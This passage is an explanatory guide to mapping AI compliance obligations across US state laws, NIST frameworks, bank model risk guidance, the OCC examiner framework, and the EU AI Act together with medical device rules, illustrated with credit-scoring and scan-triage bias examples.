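California's ADMT rules start on the same day as Colorado's and use the same term, but they cover different systems. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules apply only where the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's can cover a tool that guides or assists a decision and affects the outcome. For example, an employer might use software to rank job applicants and have a recruiter who understands the rankings read each application, with the authority to change the result. The software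 would fall outside California's rules, but Colorado's would still apply if the rankings influenced who got the job.

The notices differ too. California requires a business to give notice before or when it collects the personal information, and the notice must explain how the system works and the right to opt out. Colorado's first notice can be a short public statement with instructions for finding out more. An employer covered by both laws could not use its Colorado notice in California, even if its mapping labels both requirements "ADMT pre-use notice".

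### Static and dynamic references

A law that cites an outside document can refer to a fixed edition (a static reference) or to whichever edition is newest (a dynamic reference). The Commission's October 2026 decision on EN 18286 is static because it cites the 2026 edition. If the European standards bodies publish a new edition, the presumption of conformity will not extend to it until the Commission cites it. Colorado's reference to the "latest version" of the NIST framework was dynamic.

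Texas's AI law, House Bill 149, also has a dynamic reference, but to a different NIST document. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another recognised framework. The profile is a companion to the main framework and covers systems that generate text, images and other content. A Texas row that cites only "NIST AI RMF" therefore points to the wrong document. If NIST revises the framework but not the profile, the version that applies to the Texas defence will not change.

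With a static reference, lawmakers can read the text before they vote on it, and companies know what to prepare for. But a state law that fixed version 1.0 of NIST's framework would still apply that January 2023 text to AI agents released years later, unless the legislature amended the law.

Dynamic references stay current without new legislation, but the legal position can change the day an outside body revises the document. Colorado's 2024 Act had no transition period. If its defence had been in use, a company that complied with version 1.0 of the NIST framework could have lost the defence the day NIST released version 2.0.

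State laws that refer to NIST's AI framework also give NIST influence over the law. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. Colorado's 2024 Act was mainly about preventing discrimination by AI, so a federal instruction could have changed the benchmark in a state anti-discrimination law without a vote in Colorado.

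The effect on deployers' programmes would have been limited, because the Act itself required them to address discrimination. The defence would have been affected more because it depended on complying with the framework, although a company also had to discover and cure its violation.

The 2024 Act also had a vaguer dynamic reference. It listed adversarial testing or red teaming, "as those terms are defined or used by" NIST, as one way to discover a violation, but it didn't name a NIST document. A company would have had to search NIST's publications for a definition and decide what to do if two definitions differed.

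A law could avoid the main problems of both approaches by citing the newest edition but applying it only after a fixed period, such as six months. Companies would have time to compare the editions, and lawmakers could intervene if they disliked the changes. Without that period, a mapping needs to record both the wording of the law's reference and the edition the company last checked. If the Texas row listed only the edition, readers couldn't tell from it that the law will automatically adopt the next one.

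### The revision that has not appeared

NIST had not published a new version of its AI framework by 11 August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan. On that date its page still carried a notice that a "revised version is in progress". The "AI RMF 2.0" that marketing pages announced in spring 2026 did not exist. NIST's main AI page, last modified on 30 September, listed the framework under its old name, with no new version number.

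Related publications make this mistake easier. The same page lists a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile. A profile reorganises the framework's outcomes for a particular use, so it can look like a new edition, but it doesn't change the framework's version. A company can check an announcement by looking for a publication number, a date and a full text on NIST's own site. If any is missing, the mapping should stay at version 1.0.

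After a false announcement, staff at the software company might needlessly review all its links to the framework, or buy a vendor's "2.0" template and replace correct references with invented ones. Where a law has a dynamic reference to the framework, they might also believe that the company's legal position has changed.

The bias test is a good reason to watch for the actual revision. It is unclear from NIST's page whether the order to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion will affect Measure 2.11 on fairness and bias. If NIST deletes or rewrites that subcategory, the company will need to change one row. Its duties under Article 10 of the EU AI Act will stay the same, so it would be a mistake to drop the wider work because of a NIST revision.

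### From artificial intelligence to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, a presidential executive order directed federal agencies to refer to AI as "Super Intelligence". In a November 2026 note, *What's In A Name?*, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that the order left the legal definition unchanged. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but in federal usage the term also covers a modest credit-scoring model. The legal duties that apply to such a model are the same as before.

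NIST changed its main AI page the next day. The page, *Super intelligence* (2017), keeps its original publication date, so an automatic citation makes it look as if NIST adopted the term nine years before the order. "AI" still appears in some of the page's links. If a mapping stores only a title and year, a reader could easily mistake the page for a separate document from 2017.

The renaming has also affected NIST's publication numbers. NIST AI 100-2, last issued in 2025, classifies attacks on machine learning systems and defines the related terms. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft with the same title but a new number, SP 2400-102e2026. The announcement calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report and does not mention the old number, so a search for "AI 100-2" would miss it.

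The draft is more than a renamed copy. It focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which can carry out tasks with some independence, and adds an index of those attacks. A company that uses the publication to plan its security tests might record the change like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Edition in use | NIST AI 100-2 E2025, final |
| Successor | NIST SP 2400-102e2026, initial public draft of 9 November 2026 |
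| Comments close | 18 December 2026 |
| Change of name | "AI" becomes "SI" in NIST's wording |
| Change of content | Focus on agentic systems and a new attack index |
| Action | Keep the current links; compare the texts when NIST publishes the final version |

The name and the content need separate rows because changes to them require different work. A new name requires only an alias, so that staff can find the document under either number. New content may require new tests, such as checking whether an outsider can trick an AI agent into misusing its access to company files.

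Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout a mapping would introduce errors, because the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Texas law keep their titles, as does NIST's framework for now. Staff can avoid these errors by giving each document a permanent internal number and listing its official names beside it, with the dates each name was in use.

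## Banks and layered model risk rules

US regulators had written guidance on examining banks' credit-scoring models by 1997, long before the EU AI Act. Model risk management, the wider practice of checking such models, now overlaps with newer AI rules in both the United States and the EU. A bank that lends in both places can reuse much of its older work, but only some of the overlap has legal force. EU lawmakers wrote one link between the requirements into the AI Act, while most others exist because a compliance team judged two requirements similar enough.

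Suppose one of the software company's customers, a large European bank, replaces the credit-scoring model it buys with one it builds itself. It uses the new model for consumer loans in the EU and at its US subsidiary. Because the bank built the model, it is now the provider under the AI Act as well as a deployer. The subsidiary is a national bank, so the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises it.

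### What a validation report contains

Model risk is the possibility of loss or other harm when a bank relies on a faulty model or uses a sound one for the wrong purpose. Banks manage this risk by assigning validation to people who did not build the model. These validators first examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its theory, data and assumptions suit its purpose. They then compare its predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. The bank monitors the model after release because borrowers and the economy change.

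Validation also depends on independent challenge. Reviewers need enough expertise to find weaknesses and enough authority to get the model changed. If they report to the head of the modelling team and nobody has to answer their objections, their approval gives little assurance that the model is sound.

In this example, the validators test the model on 20,000 past loans. The model predicted 800 defaults and 830 occurred, a gap of less than 4%, which is within the bank's limit. But among the 1,000 borrowers over 65, it predicted 50 defaults and only 25 occurred. This error doesn't show in the total because the model slightly underestimated the risk of everyone else.

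A bank concerned only with its own losses might accept that result, since overestimating risk makes its lending more cautious. But the same error could lead it to refuse older applicants unfairly. The validators cannot count those refusals from this data, which covers only people who received a loan. Their report's usefulness outside model risk management depends largely on how they handle the over-65 result.

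### The end of SR 11-7

SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, was the main US reference for this work for 15 years. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinds the 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Two references in a mapping for the bank's model could therefore have become outdated on the same day.

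The replacement guidance is Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC and SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A mapping should therefore list both names under one entry.

The bank can keep its validation control, because the new guidance still covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and governance. The main changes are in which models the guidance covers and how much force it has. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with complex models may also need it.

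The new guidance also states that it sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule. The disclaimer makes it harder to read the new guidance that way.

Summaries can make the agencies' guidance sound mandatory. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that validation "must generally occur before first use", with exceptions for urgent business needs, and that the agencies "required" validation of vendors' models. These are sensible practices, but a mapping that copied this wording would list legal duties where the agencies had only described principles. A bank should still validate a model that decides on thousands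 of loans, because it still has a general duty to operate safely and soundly.

The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It applies to the scoring model, which is a conventional statistical model, but would not apply to a language model that reads applicants' documents and passes figures to the scoring model. FindKnowDo notes that the agencies expect existing governance practices to inform the controls for such tools, which leaves most of the detail to each bank.

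### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It uses the federal government's new term, "Super Intelligence" (SI). The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars:

| Pillar | Subject | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
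| Risk | What happens if it goes wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | Preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human oversight controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
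| Resilience | Containing failures and recovering from them | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars, so a spreadsheet built from the pillars would have 18 rows for 16 components.

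A footnote in the framework leaves conventional models to the April guidance, so both documents can apply to the same lending process. For example, the bank might add an AI agent that collects an applicant's documents, runs the scoring model and sends the decision. The validation report covers the accuracy of the score, but the bank also needs to know which systems the agent can open, whether it can change an income figure and who can stop it.

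Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what the framework adds for AI agents. A bank may document what an agent is allowed to do and treat its permissions as part of the attack surface, the places where an intruder could get in. A person may approve each action beforehand (human-in-the-loop) or watch the agent with a practical ability to intervene (human-on-the-loop). Monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. Validation may need to change because an agent can respond differently to identical inputs and its supplier may update the underlying model at any time.

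The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than on technical sophistication. A language model that drafts notes for loan officers would probably belong in a low tier, but the same model would belong in a higher one if it could refuse applications by itself.

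The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The April guidance does not count deterministic rule-based processes as models, so a bank that inventories only "models" could miss the riskier system.

An OCC-style tier is not equivalent to the EU's high-risk class. If the bank had a loan officer review every score, it could reasonably move the scoring model to a lower tier. The model would still be high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's exception for minor tasks does not cover systems that profile people. Broad descriptions of the Act can also lead banks to classify too many systems as high-risk. banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking* (2026) says that the Act classifies many applications such as credit scoring, fraud detection and anti-money-laundering work as high-risk, but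 the Act's entry on creditworthiness expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, which need not assess themselves against it. Someone mapping the framework to controls can still mistake its suggestions for duties. For example, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, a board may establish a risk appetite for super intelligence (SI), meaning the amount of risk it will accept. A compliance officer could easily record the lack of one as a missing control, although the OCC states that banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for SI.

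The bank would do better to use the framework for its agent, label it "examiner resource, not a requirement" and leave the scoring model under the April guidance. It should also record the date, because the OCC plans regular updates. Morrison Foerster points out that the framework gives banks an idea of what examiners may consider, and a bank that has thought about those questions will be better prepared. That is a reasonable argument for mapping every system to the framework, but sixteen rows of optional material per system would take up time that validators could spend on the over-65 error.

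The OCC also proposed new guidance on third-party risk on 11 September, according to its *2026 Bulletins* (2026) list. If the bank had kept the software company's model, it would have needed to add a note about that proposal to its vendor controls.

### The framework linked to the US Treasury

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework gives banks more detailed controls. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) dates it to 19 February 2026 and says the Treasury, two industry bodies and more than 100 financial institutions developed it. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes the partnership behind the framework, which calls it "industry-led". A mapping that listed it as a Treasury requirement would overstate its status, though Lowenstein expects state regulators to consult it when judging good practice.

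The framework adopts and expands NIST's AI framework (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). It keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds 230 control objectives, an average of just over three for each of the 72 subcategories. According to KPMG, these objectives give context to existing standards without replacing them.

This makes the link one-to-many. Under NIST's Measure 2.11 on fairness, for example, a bank might need one control for choosing which groups to compare, another for testing the results and a third for approving exceptions. The validation report could be good evidence for the second control but not cover the other two. If the bank marked the whole subcategory as met, it would lose the detail that the objectives were meant to add.

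Not every bank needs all 230 control objectives. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes a questionnaire that institutions use to determine their stage of AI adoption, and controls sorted by stage. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* presents this as a way to avoid wasting resources on controls that do not yet apply. If a bank introduces several AI agents and moves to a later stage, more objectives apply, so its mapping can also go out of date when the framework has not changed. The row should therefore store the bank's stage and the date of the questionnaire.

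KPMG's chart of the framework's main sources is already out of date because it includes SR 11-7, which the agencies rescinded 57 days after the framework appeared. The bank can keep the validation objectives, since the practice continues, and link them to the April guidance. The chart also labels version 1.0 of NIST's framework "NIST AI 600-1", which is the number of the Generative AI Profile, the document that the Texas law cites. Copying the label could send staff to the wrong text.

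### Equivalence written into EU law

Under Article 17(4) of the AI Act, a financial institution that complies with EU financial-services rules on internal governance is deemed to meet ten of the thirteen elements of a quality management system. The exceptions are the risk management system in point (g), the monitoring system in point (h) and the incident-reporting procedures in point (i).

"Deemed" means that the law treats the duty as fulfilled, so the bank does not have to show that its governance procedures match Article 17 clause by clause, as it would if its own staff had drawn the comparison. But it has to comply with the governance rules, whereas Colorado's insurers need only be subject to theirs. If a supervisor found that the bank's governance arrangements broke EU law, the bank could no longer confidently rely on Article 17(4).

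Whether Article 17(4) applies also depends on who builds the model. The software company could not use the provision for the model it sold, because it is not a financial institution. The bank did not need the provision when it bought that model, because Article 17 applies to providers. If the US subsidiary had developed the new model and supplied it to its parent, the provider might have been a company outside the EU governance rules, and the bank's lawyers would have had to check whether Article 17(4) still applied.

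The provision covers only Article 17. For example, the bank's governance rules satisfy point (f), which requires procedures for managing data, but Article 10 still requires the bank to examine the data sets behind this particular model. Article 17(4) also requires institutions to take harmonised standards into account, so EN 18286 remains relevant even to a bank that relies on its governance rules.

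Several other articles make smaller concessions:

- Article 9 lets a provider combine the Act's risk management steps with processes it already has under other EU law.
- Article 72 lets a financial institution build monitoring into its existing systems if this gives equivalent protection.
- Article 26 deems a deployer's duty to monitor a system fulfilled if the institution complies with its governance rules.

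Only the concession in Article 26 works like Article 17(4). Articles 9 and 72 let the bank use one process instead of two, but that process must still contain what the Act requires. A mapping that marked all three as "covered by banking law" would hide work the bank still has to do.

### The European Banking Authority's mapping

In November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules and guidelines for EU banks, published its own comparison of the AI Act with existing rules for banks and payment firms. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the EBA concentrated on creditworthiness and credit scoring. In a letter to the European Commission, the EBA described how financial-services law already addresses the Act's main requirements. It found no significant contradictions but expected banks to need some effort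 to combine the two sets of rules.

This is more authoritative than a vendor's crosswalk, because the EBA knows the banking rules well and helped write many of them. But finding that two laws are compatible doesn't establish that complying with one satisfies the other. For instance, the EBA's letter cannot extend Article 17(4) to Article 10. The letter also predates the July 2026 amendment, so the bank should check every reference to the Act before reusing it.

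Linklaters reports that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found only a few examples of firms applying data management standards effectively and adjusting them to AI models. Even where existing law covers data quality, many banks may not have adapted their practices to AI. The ECB intends to follow this up in its work on risk data and reporting.

### Where the validation report is enough

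The bank's validation report covers one version of the scoring model. It explains the design, compares predictions with outcomes, includes the over-65 result and records the validators' objections and the developers' replies. The bank could map it as follows:

| Rule or guidance | Is the report enough? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, validation | Yes | Nothing until the model, data or use changes |
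| US model risk guidance, monitoring | Needs an addition | Results from loans made since release |
| OCC framework, for the AI agent | Needs an addition | Tests of the agent's permissions, actions and shutdown |
| Financial-services framework, validation objectives | Yes, for the objectives it tests | Separate evidence for governance and suppliers |
| AI Act, Article 17(1)(d), testing procedures | Needs an addition | Evidence of compliance with EU governance rules, as Article 17(4) allows |
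| AI Act, Article 9, risk management | Needs an addition | Risks to applicants' rights and steps to reduce them |
| AI Act, Article 10, data | Needs an addition | Examination of the data sets for bias and gaps |
| AI Act, Annex IV, test reports | Yes, if the responsible staff date and sign it | Nothing for this item |
| AI Act, Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Needs an addition | Robustness and security tests |
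| AI Act, Article 27, fundamental rights assessment | Needs an addition | Who the loans affect, possible harms and complaint routes |
| AI Act, Article 72, monitoring after release | Needs an addition | A monitoring plan and the data it produces |
| AI Act, Article 73, incident reporting | Irrelevant | A procedure naming the authority and deadlines |

The Article 9 row shows why the validators should do more than note the over-65 result. Under US model risk guidance, they could record the error, explain that it did not threaten the bank's finances and approve the model with a limitation, but Article 9 also requires the bank to consider how the error affects applicants and reduce the risk. The bank might retrain the model, or have staff review refusals of older applicants until it has a better version. Although the high-risk duties start only in December 2027, correcting the error now would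 benefit older applicants.

Article 10 uses "validation" differently from model risk management. The Act's "validation data sets" are the data developers use to evaluate and tune a model during training. In model risk management, validation is a review by people independent of the developers. A search for "validation" would return both, and software that matches wording might pair them. But the report from the independent review might examine the Act's validation data thoroughly or not at all.

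The bank can distinguish its links by adding a column for their origin. The Article 17(1)(d) row would be marked "granted by law, Article 17(4)", and the Article 15 row "inferred by the compliance team", with a name and a reason. If an authority questioned the first link, the bank would produce evidence that it follows its governance rules. For the second, it would have to defend the comparison test by test.

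A link's origin also determines what can break it. The link to Article 17(4) survives a new edition of the bank's validation manual, provided the bank still meets the governance rules. The link to Article 15 may break, because the new manual could drop a robustness test that the compliance team relied on. Validators would have no reason to tell the AI Act team about that change unless the mapping named the test and its owner.

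## Medical devices and the meaning of risk

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and the EU AI Act both define risk, in almost the same words, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But they cover different harms. ISO 14971 counts injury and damage to health, property or the environment, while Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including equal treatment and privacy. A manufacturer that compared only the definitions could easily mark the standard as "equal" to Article 9 by mistake.

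Suppose a manufacturer sells software that ranks chest scans in the order a radiologist should read them. The radiologist still reads every scan, but a patient with a collapsed lung could die if their scan is at the bottom of the queue.

Under EU law this software is itself a medical device, and it normally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. That combination makes it high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. A tool for organising a worklist is still high-risk after the July 2026 amendment. The amendment stopped counting components used only for user assistance or efficiency as safety components, but this software is a device in its own right, not a component of one. Even a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health.

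### An acceptable average and a large gap

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer first identifies hazards and the events through which each could injure someone. It then estimates the probability and severity of each injury and compares them with limits it has set. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer tries to remove it by design, then adds protective measures, and only then relies on warnings and training. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits, and keeps collecting information after the device is sold. Article 9 follows a similar order.

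The manufacturer tests its software on past scans that show urgent disease and requires it to rank at least 90% of them as urgent.

| Patients | Scans showing urgent disease | Ranked urgent | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95% |
| Ethnic minority | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| All | 500 | 460 | 40 | 92% |

The software passes on average, but half of the urgent cases it misses are in minority patients, who make up only a fifth of all urgent cases. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the software's detection rate in minority patients is roughly 72% to 88%. If the test had included only ten urgent scans from these patients and the software had found eight, the manufacturer could not have told a real gap from chance. The test set therefore needs enough patients from each group, which a large total does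 not guarantee.

A careful team working only to ISO 14971 should still act on this result, because a missed collapsed lung is an injury to any patient. But the standard lets the manufacturer set its own limits on acceptable risk, and the software would meet a single limit applied to all patients.

Suppose that before the hospital bought the software, its radiologists reached 75% of urgent scans in time in both ethnic groups, and that they now reach every scan the software ranks as urgent. Both groups are better off with the software, so a device team could reasonably conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks. That conclusion is incomplete under Article 9, because the software has also created a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups, which better results for the majority do not reduce. The manufacturer would have to show that it had tried to close the gap, perhaps by retraining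 the model on more scans from minority patients.

Software can also harm patients' rights without injuring them. Suppose the retrained software finds urgent disease equally well in both groups but ranks minority patients' routine scans last, so they wait six days for a result instead of four. If the delay doesn't affect anyone's health, the risk is negligible under ISO 14971. The delay could still be discrimination, and the manufacturer should assess it under Article 9.

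### What carries over from the device file

The manufacturer can reuse most of its device risk file, but several parts need additions:

| Part of the device risk file | Use for Article 9 | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Carries over | Nothing, if the description still fits the product |
| Hazards and events leading to injury | Carries over for health and safety | Events that harm rights without causing injury |
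| Severity scale | Carries over in part | A way to rank discrimination or loss of privacy |
| Limits for acceptable risk | Carry over in part | Limits for each affected group |
| Test results | Carry over if split by group | Enough cases in each group |
| Weighing of benefits and risks | Does not carry over to rights | Separate reasoning about who benefits and who bears the harm |
| Data collected after sale | Carries over in part | Results and waiting times by group |

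The severity scale is the hardest part to adapt. A typical scale runs from minor discomfort to death, and a two-day delay caused by a patient's ethnic origin doesn't clearly fit anywhere on it. If staff rate the delay as "minor discomfort", the file will look complete but the entry will be wrong. A separate scale for harms to rights would avoid this, though its categories would require more judgement.

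One risk management file can hold both the device safety analysis and the fundamental rights analysis. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), takes its definition of "risk management file" from ISO 14971 and has an annex on setting criteria for when interference with fundamental rights is acceptable.

The manufacturer also needs a legal basis for the test, because measuring the gap requires data on ethnic origin. Article 4a permits this use, but its conditions on deleting the data and not sharing it are hard to reconcile with the notified body's power under Annex VII to inspect test data where necessary. The manufacturer should ask the notified body early how it will check the results, and keep the method and total counts in the file after deleting the personal data.

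Incident reporting is split the same way between device law and the AI Act. If a patient dies because the software ranked a scan too low, the manufacturer reports the death under device law. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of incidents that breach obligations protecting fundamental rights. A mapping that linked Article 73 to the existing device procedure would send injury reports to the right place but could leave nobody responsible for reporting discrimination.

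### Using the two laws together

In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national device authorities, and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives on the AI Act, published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6. It explains that the AI Act and EU medical device law apply together and complement each other. Manufacturers can build the Act's requirements into their existing quality system and keep a single set of technical documentation. The guidance is not binding. It also predates the July 2026 amendment, so its dates for the high-risk duties and any reference to the deleted Article 10(5) need checking against the current Act.

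Combining the paperwork does not reduce what it must contain. But the amendment lets the Commission, under Article 2(13), limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must adopt the acts setting these limits by 2 August 2027, and the acts must specify which systems and duties they cover and under what conditions.

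Such an act would be a legally binding mapping, made one requirement at a time. The Commission might, for example, decide that device law already covers the health and safety part of Article 9 but leave the part on fundamental rights in place. It has to compare each requirement with the Medical Devices Regulation, so a manufacturer can't gain the exemption by following ISO 14971 more thoroughly. Until the Commission adopts an act, a manufacturer's claim of equivalence is only its own opinion.

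The regulation that the European Union adopted in July also sets three dates that fall before the high-risk duties reach medical devices on 2 August 2028:

- By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the Act's risk and quality management with existing systems.
- By 2 September 2027, it must provide guidance and a template for monitoring plans.
- By 28 January 2028, notified bodies that assess AI under their device-law status must apply for designation under the AI Act.

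The third date concerns the notified body, but it could also delay the manufacturer. Designations under the Act will use codes for product type and technology. The scan software would probably need a body with codes AIP 0111, for products under the Medical Devices Regulation, and AIH 0204, for AI that processes images. If the manufacturer's usual notified body does not obtain both, it may need a different one.

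### Moving devices between the Annex's sections

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products under Section A must meet the Act's requirements as well as those of the product law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B. The Act's requirements are supposed to apply to their manufacturers through the product law instead.

Medical devices are in Section A, but the Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 to revise EU device law would move them to Section B. The negotiations on the AI Act amendment also covered this move. According to Medical Device Network, Parliament supported it by a large majority on 26 March 2026. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the final agreement kept devices in Section A and moved only machinery. A manufacturer that stopped its Article 9 work after Parliament's vote would have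 acted too early.

The industry association MedTech Europe then called the revision of device law the next "critical vehicle" for its concerns. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament was due to vote in December. National health ministers agreed the Council's position on 8 December, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text, so the correct entry for now is "Section A, change proposed".

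If lawmakers did move devices to Section B, the manufacturer's finished mapping would change like this:

| Row | Section A (current law) | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1), classification | High-risk | Still high-risk |
| Articles 9 to 15 and 17, system and quality requirements | Apply from 2 August 2028 | No direct effect |
| Article 26, duties of the hospital as deployer | Apply from 2 August 2028 | No direct effect |
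| Article 4a, permission to use sensitive data | Available now | Unavailable, on a literal reading |
| Article 73, reports of rights breaches | Apply to high-risk devices | No direct effect |
| ISO 14971 and device law | Apply to health and safety | Unchanged by the move itself |

The case in the first row could cause errors in compliance software. A program that assigns Articles 9 to 15 to every system labelled "high-risk" would keep assigning them to the scan software after those duties no longer applied, because the label would still be correct.

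The Article 4a row is easy to miss because the article permits something rather than requiring it. Article 2(2) lists the only provisions that apply to high-risk systems under Section B, and Article 4a is not among them. The manufacturer might still want to compare results between ethnic groups but would need another legal basis for using the data. A reform meant to reduce the manufacturer's burden could therefore make its most useful bias test harder to run.

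Deleting the affected rows would also be a mistake, because requirements can return through product law, as they are set to do for machinery. The Commission must add requirements reflecting those of the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, following the AI Act's harmonised standards gives a presumption of conformity with the new requirements. A machine maker can therefore keep its controls and evidence and change the legal reference once the new text exists.

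The Commission's proposal for devices offers less certainty. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes this as a power the Commission would retain, whereas for machinery it must act by a deadline. The manufacturer could face a period in which Article 9 no longer applied and nothing had replaced its coverage of fundamental rights.

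Supporters of the move want a single set of rules and one route to approval. Gilbert, an expert quoted by Medical Device Network, welcomes the idea but expects a "disorderly transition" before the benefits arrive. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. When the Council adopted its position, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* repeated the concern about weaker AI safety requirements. The association is not neutral, because its members would lose work if fewer products needed independent tests, but the scan example gives its concern some support. Device law already deals with injuries from missed disease, so a second analysis of those injuries would add little. However, device law has no requirement comparable to the AI Act's to assess discrimination that causes no injury. Article 2(13) could remove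 the duplication while keeping the AI Act's requirement, so it is the better solution if the Commission uses it in time.

### Quality rules in the United States

Since 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required device manufacturers to follow its Quality Management System Regulation. The regulation incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, the international standard for device quality systems. This is a static reference, so a newer edition would not become the US rule until the FDA amended the regulation.

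Many older mappings now cite sections that no longer exist. Manufacturers used to cite section 820.30 of the federal regulations for design controls, but the FDA removed that section, and the corresponding requirements are in clause 7.3 of ISO 13485. The engineering work may hardly have changed, but someone who searches the new regulation for the old number could conclude that the FDA had abolished design controls.

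ISO 13485 has different legal effects in the United States and the EU. US regulation makes the standard's requirements binding, while the harmonised European version is voluntary but gives a presumption of conformity with parts of EU device law. A single mapping row reading "ISO 13485: US and EU" would hide this difference, as well as the FDA's additional rules on records, labelling and packaging. An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a manufacturer from FDA inspections.

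Unlike Article 9, neither ISO 13485 nor the FDA's regulation covers fundamental rights. The 80% result matters in the United States because it affects how safe and effective the software is for some patients. The same test report can support both files, but the US file does not need the analysis of unequal waiting times that caused no injury.

### Changes planned in advance

The manufacturer wants to retrain its model on 5,000 more scans from minority patients. It will release the new version only if the software finds at least 90% of urgent cases in every group. US and EU law both have special rules for changes planned in advance, with different effects.

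In the United States, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, if retrained software found only 89% of urgent cases in one group and the plan required more, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

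The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a term that excludes changes the provider planned in the initial assessment. Article 43(4) confirms this exclusion for systems that continue to learn after sale, provided the technical documentation describes the changes. If the manufacturer had documented its retraining plan in time for the initial assessment, the new version would not need another assessment under the Act.

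EU device law has its own rules on when a notified body must approve a change, so this does not settle the question there. FDA authorisation also does not count as an assessment under the AI Act. The manufacturer could write one technical plan for both markets, but its mapping should have separate rows for the FDA's authorisation, the AI Act assessment and the notified body's approval under EU device law.

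Scan software first sold in the EU before 2 August 2028 keeps its exemption under Article 111(2) of the AI Act only until its design changes significantly. Retraining in 2029 could be such a change, even if the FDA had authorised it years earlier. The exception for planned changes might not help, because it depends on an initial assessment under the Act, which the older software would never have had. An update that needed no new application in the United States could therefore bring the software under all of the Act's high-risk requirements in the EU. The manufacturer should still correct the gap, ideally by retraining before August 2028, rather than keep the worse model in use to preserve the exemption.

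## Frontier developers with one safety framework for several laws

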